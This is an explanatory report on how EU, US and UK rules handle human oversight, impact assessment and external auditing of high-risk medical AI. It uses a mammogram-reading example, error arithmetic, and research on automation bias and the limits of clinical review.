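# Human oversight and external auditing of high-risk medical AI: what the rules can and cannot guarantee

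## What the rules require and the terms they use

Medical AI is software that uses patterns learned from data to diagnose, treat or monitor patients. It analyzes scans, suggests prescriptions, drafts clinic notes and guides surgical instruments. When its mistakes could injure someone, lawmakers and hospitals rely mainly on three safeguards: a clinician who can review or overrule the software, a written assessment of its risks before use, and an examination by an outside organization.

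### An AI that reads mammograms

Suppose a hospital in the European Union (EU) buys software that reads screening mammograms, the breast X-rays that doctors use to look for cancer in women without symptoms. The software gives each woman a risk score and marks any suspicious areas on the image.

Before the manufacturer can sell the software, a notified body checks its evidence. Notified bodies are private organisations that EU states designate to certify medical devices. A careful examiner would look for external validation, a test of the system on patients from places that supplied none of its training data. Then, before anyone uses the software, hospital staff write an impact assessment, a structured document that sets out the system's likely harms and the measures against them. They might note that the manufacturer trained the software on images from a different make of scanner than the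 hospital's, and decide to run it in the background for a month before anyone relies on it. After these steps, a radiologist looks at a woman's images and the software's marks, and decides whether to call her back for more tests.

A year on, the hospital could commission an external audit, in which a team that neither built the software nor uses it compares the software's scores with the cancers found since. The notified body's check before sale is also an external audit in the broad sense, because that body neither built the system nor uses it. The later audit could reveal performance drift, a change in accuracy over time as patients, equipment or software change, which a radiologist who sees one woman at a time would find hard to notice. But the radiologist is the only one in this chain who looks at the individual woman and can correct an error about her before it does any harm.

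### Terms for the human check

The radiologist in this example is a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each AI output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the software would clear the plainly normal mammograms by itself while a radiologist watched the worklist and could step in. In retrospective review, a person checks some or all AI decisions after they have taken effect. For example, a radiologist might check a sample of the cleared mammograms the following week, when the woman may already have received a letter telling her that all is well. "Human oversight" can mean any of these arrangements, so it helps to check which one a policy refers to.

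Sensitivity and specificity describe how accurate the software is on its own. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. If the software screens 1,000 women, 10 of whom have cancer, a sensitivity of 90% means it flags 9 of the 10 and misses one. A specificity of 90% means it clears 891 of the 990 healthy women and flags the other 99. Of the 108 women flagged for the radiologist, only 9 (one in twelve) have cancer, so most flags are false alarms even though the software is fairly good.

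The reviewer's catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The software above is wrong 100 times (99 false alarms and one missed cancer), so a radiologist who corrects 80 of these errors has a catch rate of 80%. A wrongful override occurs when the reviewer replaces a correct output with a wrong decision, for instance by dismissing one of the nine cancers the software found. A reviewer can have a high catch rate despite making a serious error. A radiologist who dismissed all 99 false alarms but also overlooked the cancer the software missed would score 99%.

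Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or a lack of output, with too little checking. A lack of output matters a good deal in screening, because the software's most dangerous error is failing to mark an abnormality. Deskilling, the loss of a clinician's unaided ability through regular use of AI, happens more slowly and could lower the catch rate over the years even if the software did not change.

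### What EU law requires of the manufacturer

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), a general law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body, called a notified body, to assess the product before sale. Most AI that supports diagnosis or treatment meets both conditions. Some products in Class I, the lowest risk class in device law, do not, because manufacturers may certify the products themselves. The mammogram reader is a medical device and needs assessment by a notified body, so it is high-risk.

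Article 14 governs human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the wording in force since July 2026. The manufacturer, or "provider" in the Act's vocabulary, must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. It can build the means of oversight into the software, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. Whatever it chooses has to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people who do the overseeing must be in a position, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

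- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to spot anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

For the mammogram-reading software, this might mean instructions that name the kinds of breast tissue on which it performs poorly, marks on the image rather than only a result, a field where the radiologist can enter a different result, and a way to switch the software off while the clinic keeps operating. The article leaves such choices to the manufacturer.

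Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output, so a human on the loop can satisfy it if the risks allow. The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd: at least two competent people must separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it. That rule does not cover cancer readings. Article 14 also does not set a minimum catch rate.

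Lawmakers designed human oversight to complement the Act's other requirements. Its stated aim is to deal in particular with risks that remain after the manufacturer has met those requirements, such as errors left for a radiologist to catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the other requirements as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

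The clause on automation bias is unusual because it writes a finding from psychology into a product-safety law. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between manufacturers and the organisations that use their systems. The manufacturer must enable users to be aware of the bias. But whether a radiologist gives in to it probably depends at least as much on the caseload and the rota, which the manufacturer does not control, as on awareness. Users who know about the bias may also fail to resist it, so a manufacturer could put a clear warning in the manual, train every user and comply with this part of the article while radiologists went on accepting wrong outputs at the same rate as before.

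### What EU law requires of the hospital

The hospital is a "deployer", and its duties are in Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior doctor who can see that the software is wrong but needs a consultant's permission to depart from it is competent but lacks the authority Article 26 requires.

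The hospital has other duties while the system is in use. It must follow the manufacturer's instructions and, as far as it controls the input data, make sure they are relevant and representative. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the manufacturer immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for breast screening, because a cancer that the software missed may not be detected until the next round, a year or more later. By then, a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have no log to examine.

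Article 26 expressly preserves the hospital's freedom to organise its own resources. It sets no minimum reading time per image and no ceiling on caseload, and "necessary support" is the nearest it comes to either. The paragraph on telling people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them applies only to systems in Annex III, a separate list of sensitive uses. It therefore does not reach software that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. (Article 27 requires some deployers to write an impact assessment, as Canada's directive on automated decision-making does for federal departments.)

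Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, take a hypothetical breast cancer system through ten compliance steps, from procurement to incident reporting, and assign each duty to a hospital department. They argue that staff cannot oversee or override a system whose limits they do not understand, so hospitals should start training them well before the law requires it. They cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt prepared for the Act's obligations. Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, which gives hospitals a reason to prepare.

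### When the European duties begin

Neither article applies to medical devices yet. Under the original Act, the high-risk duties would have applied to them from 2 August 2027, but the EU changed the timetable in 2026. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the summary in its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June.

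The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. It confirms that the part of the Act containing Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product such as a medical device. For the uses listed in Annex III, the date is 2 December 2027. Advice that hospitals received before this amendment may give the wrong date. Even the guide by Dennstädt and colleagues, published in June 2026, gives August 2026 as the deadline.

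Lawmakers delayed the rules because technical standards and the national arrangements for assessing products were late, which made compliance costlier than they had expected. The delay will have effects beyond 2028 because, under a transitional rule, the Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. A private clinic that installs a mammogram reader in July 2028 could run it for years without Article 14 or 26 applying to it, provided that the manufacturer does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may matter for public hospitals.

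The amendment also weakened the duty on AI literacy. The original Act required organisations to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, but they now need only take measures to support that literacy. Article 26 separately requires trained overseers, but a hospital no longer has a general duty to bring all staff up to a sufficient level. Lawmakers also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", so an AI feature that only assists the user or speeds up the work does not become high-risk just because it is part of a regulated device. This change does not exempt a mammogram reader sold as a device in its own right.

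Taylor Wessing reports that device manufacturers' trade associations lobbied to have the AI requirements applied through device law alone, and that Parliament at one stage proposed this. The final text did this for machinery but not for medical devices. The Commission gained the power to lift particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection, and a separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework. The date set in law is therefore August 2028, but exactly what will apply then is still undecided.

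### The United States: device review and its exemption

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI if it is a medical device, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes the regulated products as a subset of the AI used in health care. For many devices, the FDA itself examines the manufacturer's evidence before sale, whereas the EU would leave this examination to a notified body.

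Congress drew the edge of that subset in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. The agency explains how it reads the exemption in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January 2026 to replace a version from 2022, and reissued on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance does not bind anyone, although the statute behind it does. As the full transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) sets out, software escapes the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

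1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

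Software that reads mammograms fails the first criterion because it analyses an image, so it is a device however closely a radiologist supervises it. Software that works from the radiologist's written report may be exempt, depending on whether the doctor can review the basis for its recommendations. One FDA example that can be exempt on this condition is software that uses a woman's family history, earlier mammogram results and BRCA1 status (mutations in this gene raise the risk of breast cancer) to recommend that the doctor consider more frequent mammograms or an additional ultrasound. In another FDA example, the software uses the medical record and the latest mammography report to list options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but the FDA still counts it as a device because the doctor cannot find out which items in the record it considered,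 whether the developers kept their training and test data properly apart, or which variables drove the recommendation.

The two examples differ in what the manufacturer discloses, and nothing in the second suggests that its software is less accurate. For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the intended patients, the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends noting anything missing or unexpected in the individual patient's data.

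The agency also does not accept that a professional can review the basis of a recommendation when a decision is urgent and critical. It cites automation bias, which it says leads people to follow wrong advice or to miss something because no alert prompted them. It expects this bias to grow when there is no time to weigh other information. Software that detects a stroke or sepsis and sounds an alarm therefore remains a device.

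The FDA used to require exempt software to offer a list of options. It now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Hooper Lundy highlights this loosening, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the whole revision as incremental. That seems fair for the text as a whole, but this particular change relies more on the reviewer, because a doctor has to choose from a list but can simply agree with a single recommendation.

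American rules may refer to AI as "super intelligence" or "SI", because President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to use those terms in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the new term covers the same technologies and that agencies need not revise earlier documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

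### When a promise of review replaces another safeguard

Under the American exemption, a developer whose software meets the first three criteria can take it out of device regulation by making its recommendations open to review by a professional. The professional's ability to check the software then replaces the regulator's examination as a safeguard for the patient.

The exchange is sensible in some ways. Software that looks up drug interactions or matches a diagnosis to a published guideline does much the same job as a reference book, and a doctor with time to spare can check it against the source. Requiring a device review for every such tool would take up the regulator's time with products that seldom hurt anyone. The weakness is that the legal test concerns what the software is meant to make possible. The FDA says that some developers may need to run usability tests, but the exemption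 does not depend on evidence that doctors review the basis for the software's recommendations in practice, or on what share of errors they catch when they do.

Britain has drawn a similar line for AI that takes notes. Ambient voice technology, also known as an AI scribe, records a consultation and turns it into a transcript, a summary or a letter. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), works through nine examples. A scribe is a medical device if it saves its notes without review and then orders tests by itself, but not if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests billing and record codes for a clinician to review.

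The MHRA also counts a product as a device, even if a clinician reviews the diagnoses it suggests, when it shows little or none of its reasoning, since the clinician would then have to rely on the software's judgement. This is close to the FDA's fourth criterion. A scribe with purely clerical functions also becomes a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer does not exempt a product whose other materials make medical claims.

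An exempt scribe can still do harm. The MHRA describes hallucination, the invention of content, as a well-known behaviour of the generative AI in many of these products. If a summary contains a drug dose that nobody mentioned, the clinician who reads the draft is the main safeguard against it entering the record. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that suppliers previously had to register their products as Class I devices to join the health service's list of self-certified suppliers. According to the BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates argue that the policy relies on clinicians to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess. But in *Ambient voice technology regulation*, techUK, the technology industry's trade association, welcomes the policy's clarity.

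The critics have a point about training, but the protection that scribes lost was limited. In Britain, only devices in Class IIa and above need certification by an outside body. Class I registration brings duties under device law but rests on the manufacturer's own declaration. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare has also raised this weakness. So an outside body had not necessarily examined these products before July either.

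Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) reports that some assessments in the EU have used the same reasoning to conclude that a scribe might not be a medical device at all if a doctor confirms its draft. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to medical software mainly through device law, so a scribe excluded from device law because a doctor reviews its drafts would usually fall outside the human oversight rules in Articles 14 and 26 as well. Its manufacturer would then have no duty to design it for effective oversight. The hospital would still have to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, because that duty covers AI systems in general, but it would not have to assign the review to someone with the training, authority and support that Article 26 requires. European authorities now appear to be moving towards treating scribes as devices, and even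 as devices that need assessment by a notified body, though the debate continues.

Medical devices built on generative AI are hard to test in advance because their outputs vary. In a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about these devices' benefits and risks before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The devices range from software that reports a risk score to systems that prescribe medication on their own. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Crowell, summarises the discussion paper.

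## When a human check helps and when it does harm: the arithmetic

A reviewer who can correct an AI's mistakes can also change its correct answers to wrong ones. Review reduces errors overall only if the corrections outnumber the new errors, which depends on how often the AI is wrong before review.

### The break-even condition

Let e be the AI's error rate, c the reviewer's catch rate and o the wrongful-override rate, measured as a share of the AI's correct outputs. The reviewer removes a share e × c of errors. But the AI is right in a share 1 − e of cases, and in those the reviewer adds (1 − e) × o. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

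e × c > (1 − e) × o

Suppose some software is wrong 5% of the time, and its reviewer catches half of its errors but wrongly overrides 3% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the software makes 50 errors and the reviewer corrects 25 of them. The reviewer also wrongly overrides 3% of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 28.5 errors on average. The total rises from 50 errors to 53.5, so patients would have been slightly better off with no review.

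Now suppose the manufacturer cuts the error rate to 1%, or 10 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who still catches half of the errors corrects 5, so review helps only if the reviewer wrongly overrides fewer than 5 of the 990 correct outputs, a rate below about 0.5%. If the wrongful-override rate stayed at 3%, review would raise the total from 10 errors to about 35.

| AI error rate | Highest tolerable wrongful-override rate if the reviewer catches 50% of errors | The same if the reviewer catches 80% |
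|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.08% |

As the software improves, a reviewer has to wrongly override fewer of its correct outputs to remain useful. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, even a reviewer who caught every error would do net harm by wrongly overriding more than about 1% of the correct outputs.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, make the same comparison more generally, between "corrective overriding" and "detrimental overriding". They use "synergy" only for teams that beat both the AI alone and the unaided human. In seven clinical case studies, they also found what they call a dominance trap, in which people may correct the AI less when it is much more accurate than they are. The catch rate can then fall along with the AI's error rate, which makes the condition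 even harder to meet.

### Errors that differ in severity

The condition counts every error equally, but a missed cancer can delay treatment by a year or more, while a false alarm often means an extra appointment and some anxious days. Suppose a radiologist reviewing 1,000 mammograms finds one cancer that the software missed and needlessly recalls 20 healthy women it had cleared. The review adds 19 errors overall, but it is still worth having if finding the cancer matters more than sparing 20 women a recall, and most people would probably agree that it does.

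A review can also do harm while reducing the number of errors, if the errors it adds are more severe than those it removes. A radiologist who dismisses 30 false alarms and one real cancer has reduced the number of errors by 29 but may have left the patients worse off. Anyone who defends a review on grounds of severity therefore needs to know which errors it removes, as well as how many.

The right weights depend on the setting. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that sensitivity comes first in screening, whereas a doctor confirming an existing suspicion may strike a different balance. Gitau works on software that identifies plasma cells in bone marrow. Doctors count these cells to diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Such software could do well on average because it handles typical cells well, yet fail on an unusual form that is most common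 in aggressive disease. A reviewer's average catch rate can likewise hide failures on unusual but serious cases.

A hospital also has to decide whether to recall a woman when the radiologist and the software disagree. Recalling her if either one finds something suspicious catches more cancers than requiring both to, but it also recalls more healthy women. Campagner and colleagues point out that requiring both can be more accurate when a disease is rare, because it cuts false alarms. In breast screening, the rule that makes fewer errors overall may therefore miss more cancers.

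### Why two checks are not independent

Suppose that 60 women in 10,000 screens have cancer and the software misses 6 of them. A radiologist who finds 70% of cancers unaided would, at that rate, find about 4 of the 6 and leave about 2. But the radiologist has seen the software's all-clear and may search those images less thoroughly. If the detection rate falls to 40% as a result, the radiologist finds only 2 or 3 of the 6 and leaves about 4. The number of missed cancers has doubled, although the software is no worse and the radiologist no less skilled. (The 40% is an illustration; the next section gives measured catch rates.)

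Even the figure of 2 is probably optimistic, because the 70% is an average over all cancers and the 6 that the software missed are likely to be harder to spot than average. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites research on mammograms which found that lesions that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI. It compares this with a software engineering experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than if their failures had been independent. One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for any program, and some images may likewise be harder for any reader.

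In a worked example from Amoei and colleagues, a hospital compares unaided clinicians with a language model on 1,000 cases. The clinician alone is wrong in 80 cases, the model alone in 60, and both in 15. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases, roughly half as many.

In the same figures, the clinician is right in 60 of the 75 cases that the model gets wrong, a catch rate of 80%. If their errors were independent, the rate would be about 90%. If the clinician's opinion always prevailed, the hospital would correct those 60 errors but add 80 from the cases in which only the clinician was wrong, so total errors would rise from 75 to 95. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to a second, independent clinician instead of automatically accepting the model's or the clinician's answer.

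A reviewer can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the odds that a woman has cancer are 1 to 99, and the radiologist sees a shadow that is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. The odds become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. The software then flags the image because of the same shadow. The flag adds no information, but a radiologist who treats it as an independent opinion of equal strength multiplies the odds by ten again and arrives at a probability of about 50%.

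Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. In the model from *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), people who combine evidence correctly never do worse when they see the AI's output, because they can always ignore it, but people who double-count can do worse even when the output is informative.

How much worse depends on how far the AI's information duplicates the person's own:

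- If there is little overlap, AI advice helps even a person who double-counts.
- At a middling overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and only a strong one improves them.
- If the overlap is large, the person never does best with AI help, and the better choice is either the person alone or, once the AI is good enough, the AI alone.

Automation eventually becomes the best option in all three cases if the AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. The assumption that people do not improve seems too strong for a profession with regular training.

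Double-counting also has some experimental support. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises a 2023 study of professional radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, in which AI predictions did not improve performance on average. The radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, but they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight. So a reviewer can perform poorly without deferring too much to the AI.

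A second check can still be useful. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which language models' errors differed more from doctors' errors than from each other's. Campagner and colleagues found that a human-AI team can outperform both of its members despite automation bias, as long as the two tend to fail on different cases.

### Rare errors and attention

Missed cancers are also hard to catch because they are rare. If the software in the example clears 90% of the healthy women, it clears about 8,950 women in all, of whom 6, or about one in 1,500, have cancer. A radiologist who checked 50 of these all-clears a day would come across a missed cancer about once in six working weeks. The same radiologist would see a cancer every three or four days if reading 50 unsorted mammograms a day.

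*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial control rooms, cites vigilance experiments that found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Reading mammograms is more active than watching a dial, so this limit may not carry over directly. It applies better to a human on the loop, who monitors an automated system and steps in when something goes wrong.

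### Oversight as signal detection

Two reviewers with the same skill can have very different catch rates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) explain why in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, using signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out faint signals from noise. Here the signal is evidence that an AI output is wrong. In this theory, a reviewer's catch rate depends on both "sensitivity", the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias, the readiness to report an error on given evidence. "Discrimination" is a clearer name for the first, because sensitivity in medicine usually means the share of sick patients flagged.

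The reviewer in the first example caught 50% of errors and wrongly overrode 3% of correct outputs. The table below shows what happens if that reviewer becomes more or less suspicious but no better or worse at telling errors from correct outputs. The calculation uses the textbook version of the theory, which assumes that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width. The software again makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases.

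| Reviewer's attitude | Catch rate | Wrongful-override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to override | 27% | 0.6% | about 42 |
| As in the first example | 50% | 3% | about 54 |
| Quick to override | 80% | 15% | about 152 |

The reluctant reviewer misses almost three-quarters of the software's errors but is the only one of the three who reduces the total number of errors. The reviewer in the bottom row corrects 15 more of the software's errors than the one in the middle row, but wrongly overrides about 114 more correct outputs. The extra interventions do more good than harm only if an uncorrected AI error is, on average, at least about eight times as harmful as a wrongful override. This may well be true in screening when the AI error is a missed cancer and the override leads to an unnecessary recall.

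If the software were wrong only 1% of the time, a reviewer with the same ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones could hardly reduce the total number of errors. The reviewer would do best to override only on overwhelming evidence, which would catch about 7% of the software's errors and reduce the total, including the reviewer's own mistakes, from 10 to 9.7 per 1,000 cases.

Telling staff to be more suspicious may change only their response bias, so that they override more of the software's correct results as well as more of its errors. To catch more errors without more wrongful overrides, a hospital has to improve discrimination, the staff's ability to tell errors from correct results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks this down into whether the reviewer has access to the relevant clues, notices them and interprets them correctly. A radiologist checking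 software that looks for bleeding on head scans might need to see the software's confidence and know which kinds of bleed it tends to miss.

People's ability to tell an AI's errors from its correct outputs does seem to depend on design. In two online experiments reported in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, participants checked information that an AI had extracted. How well they found errors varied with what they had learned beforehand and how the screen presented the information.

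### Four conditions, and a radiologist with a full worklist

The calculations so far have taken the reviewer's catch rate as given. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) try to identify what a reviewer needs to achieve a good one. They start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

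Imagine a radiologist at four in the afternoon with 60 mammograms left to review by five.

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The radiologist probably has it, since the software has a field for entering a different result. The radiologist would lack it if the clinic's computer sent out the all-clear letters before the radiologist reached the images. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a choice that only appears to change something.

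Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. The radiologist has one minute per woman to look at the images, the software's marks and perhaps the images from her last visit. That may be enough to spot an obvious tumour, but it leaves little time to work out whether an image has no marks because the tissue is healthy or because the software performs poorly on that kind of tissue. The radiologist may never have learned which kinds of tissue those are.

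Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out, including staying attentive to the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A radiologist who has just accepted forty normal results in a row is in a similar position, and fatigue makes it even harder to stay attentive.

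Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. The radiologist wants to find cancers but also has to finish the list, and the clinic may have bought the software to get through lists faster. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict. They add that accountability can help or hinder oversight. A duty to explain decisions may keep reviewers alert, but if they have to file a report only when they override the software, they may let a doubtful result stand. In signal-detection terms, such a rule makes reviewers more reluctant to override the software without making them better at telling its correct results from its wrong ones.

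The radiologist therefore meets the condition of causal power but is doubtful on the other three, largely because there is so little time. A manufacturer can supply the override field, but the hospital sets the worklist. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions with research on job design and recommends work that is stimulating, gives people some autonomy and lets them see that their contribution matters. A clinic is unlikely to be able to offer such work at one image a minute.

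More time would help, but it would use up the time that the software was bought to save. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, argues that proper oversight demands the very time, attention and expertise that automation was supposed to free. The paper applies this criticism to general-purpose AI, which takes over a person's whole analysis. It accepts that people can oversee narrow tools, because they only have to judge whether the output makes sense in a wider context that they know. Software that reads mammograms is a narrow tool, but the radiologist still has to look at the image again to find a cancer that the software missed, so oversight still takes up the time saved.

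### Bainbridge and the leftover tasks

Bainbridge wrote about chemical plants and aircraft, where an operator was supposed to take over when the automation failed. She observed that designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them.

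She found a more serious irony in monitoring. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, she argued, deciding which of its decisions to accept is "an impossible task" for a human. Keeping a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

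Bainbridge also argued that operators' skills fade without use, yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. A hospital would do the opposite if it bought very accurate software and then cut its radiologists' practice at reading images without it.

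The comparison with radiology has limits. Bainbridge's operator could not check a fast computer's decisions in real time, whereas a radiologist can examine the same image as the software, though this is demanding. The skills problem carries over more easily, and so does her advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. When software misses a cancer on a mammogram, the failure is not obvious, because the software gives the same all-clear as it would for a healthy woman.

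Bainbridge still saw a role for operators. She suggested alarms for rare events, a short period of hands-on control in each shift, and simulator practice where hands-on control was impractical. She warned against making the computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green uses these doubts to make an argument about law. He examined 41 documents, mostly proposed or enacted legislation, on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some called for human discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement.

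Green reviews experiments and field studies and concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations of the algorithm's output do little to reduce either error. Green therefore argues that the policies themselves do harm. They create a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have to improve or abandon. They also shift blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the employees who operate it.

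Green cites a Wisconsin court case over software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The state's supreme court accepted the software's use in sentencing as long as judges exercised their own discretion, and upheld the sentence partly because it would have been the same without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that allowing it to do so raises all the concerns about its accuracy again. In another case, Detroit police arrested a man after a false match by facial recognition software. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

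In medicine, the argument is strongest for the American decision-support software that is exempt from device regulation partly because a doctor can review it. It is weaker for the European AI mammogram reader, which needs an outside assessment in any case.

Green would still require algorithms to be supervised. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why it should use it at all, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and obtain public approval. Green also argues that some tools, such as police facial recognition, would be unjust even if they were accurate, so even perfect oversight would not justify them. That objection is weaker for cancer detection, where patients mostly want accuracy.

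### The reply from defenders of oversight

Defenders of human oversight can accept most of Green's evidence and still reject the conclusion. In studies where reviewers did badly, they often had little time, poor information or no training in the system's errors. Sterz and colleagues treat these as conditions an organisation can change, and they cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. Green also acknowledges one, in which staff at a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania overrode many mistakes made by a risk-scoring tool.

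A reviewer can also have information that the software lacks. Campagner and colleagues borrow the term "broken leg" from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who imagined a formula that correctly predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema until he breaks his leg. A radiologist who knows that a woman has had surgery may recognise a scar where the software marks a tumour. The software's average accuracy does not show whether it is right in such a case, and without the radiologist there would be no source for that information.

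Gaube and colleagues add that a single reviewer was never supposed to catch everything. They describe several layers of oversight, in which a radiologist corrects individual results, specialists look for performance drift across many patients, and compliance staff can demand changes. A run of similar corrections by radiologists can also reveal a fault that no single case would show. This only works if somebody collects the corrections and has the authority to suspend the software.

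These replies refute the claim that human oversight cannot work. They give much weaker support to a law that requires a reviewer but no evidence of what the reviewer achieves, and many defenders of oversight agree with Green on this point. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) says that simply adding a human does not ensure better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Automation* that medical oversight requires real competence and independence, not just a doctor's formal presence. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues describe a seminar where researchers discussed what effective oversight is.

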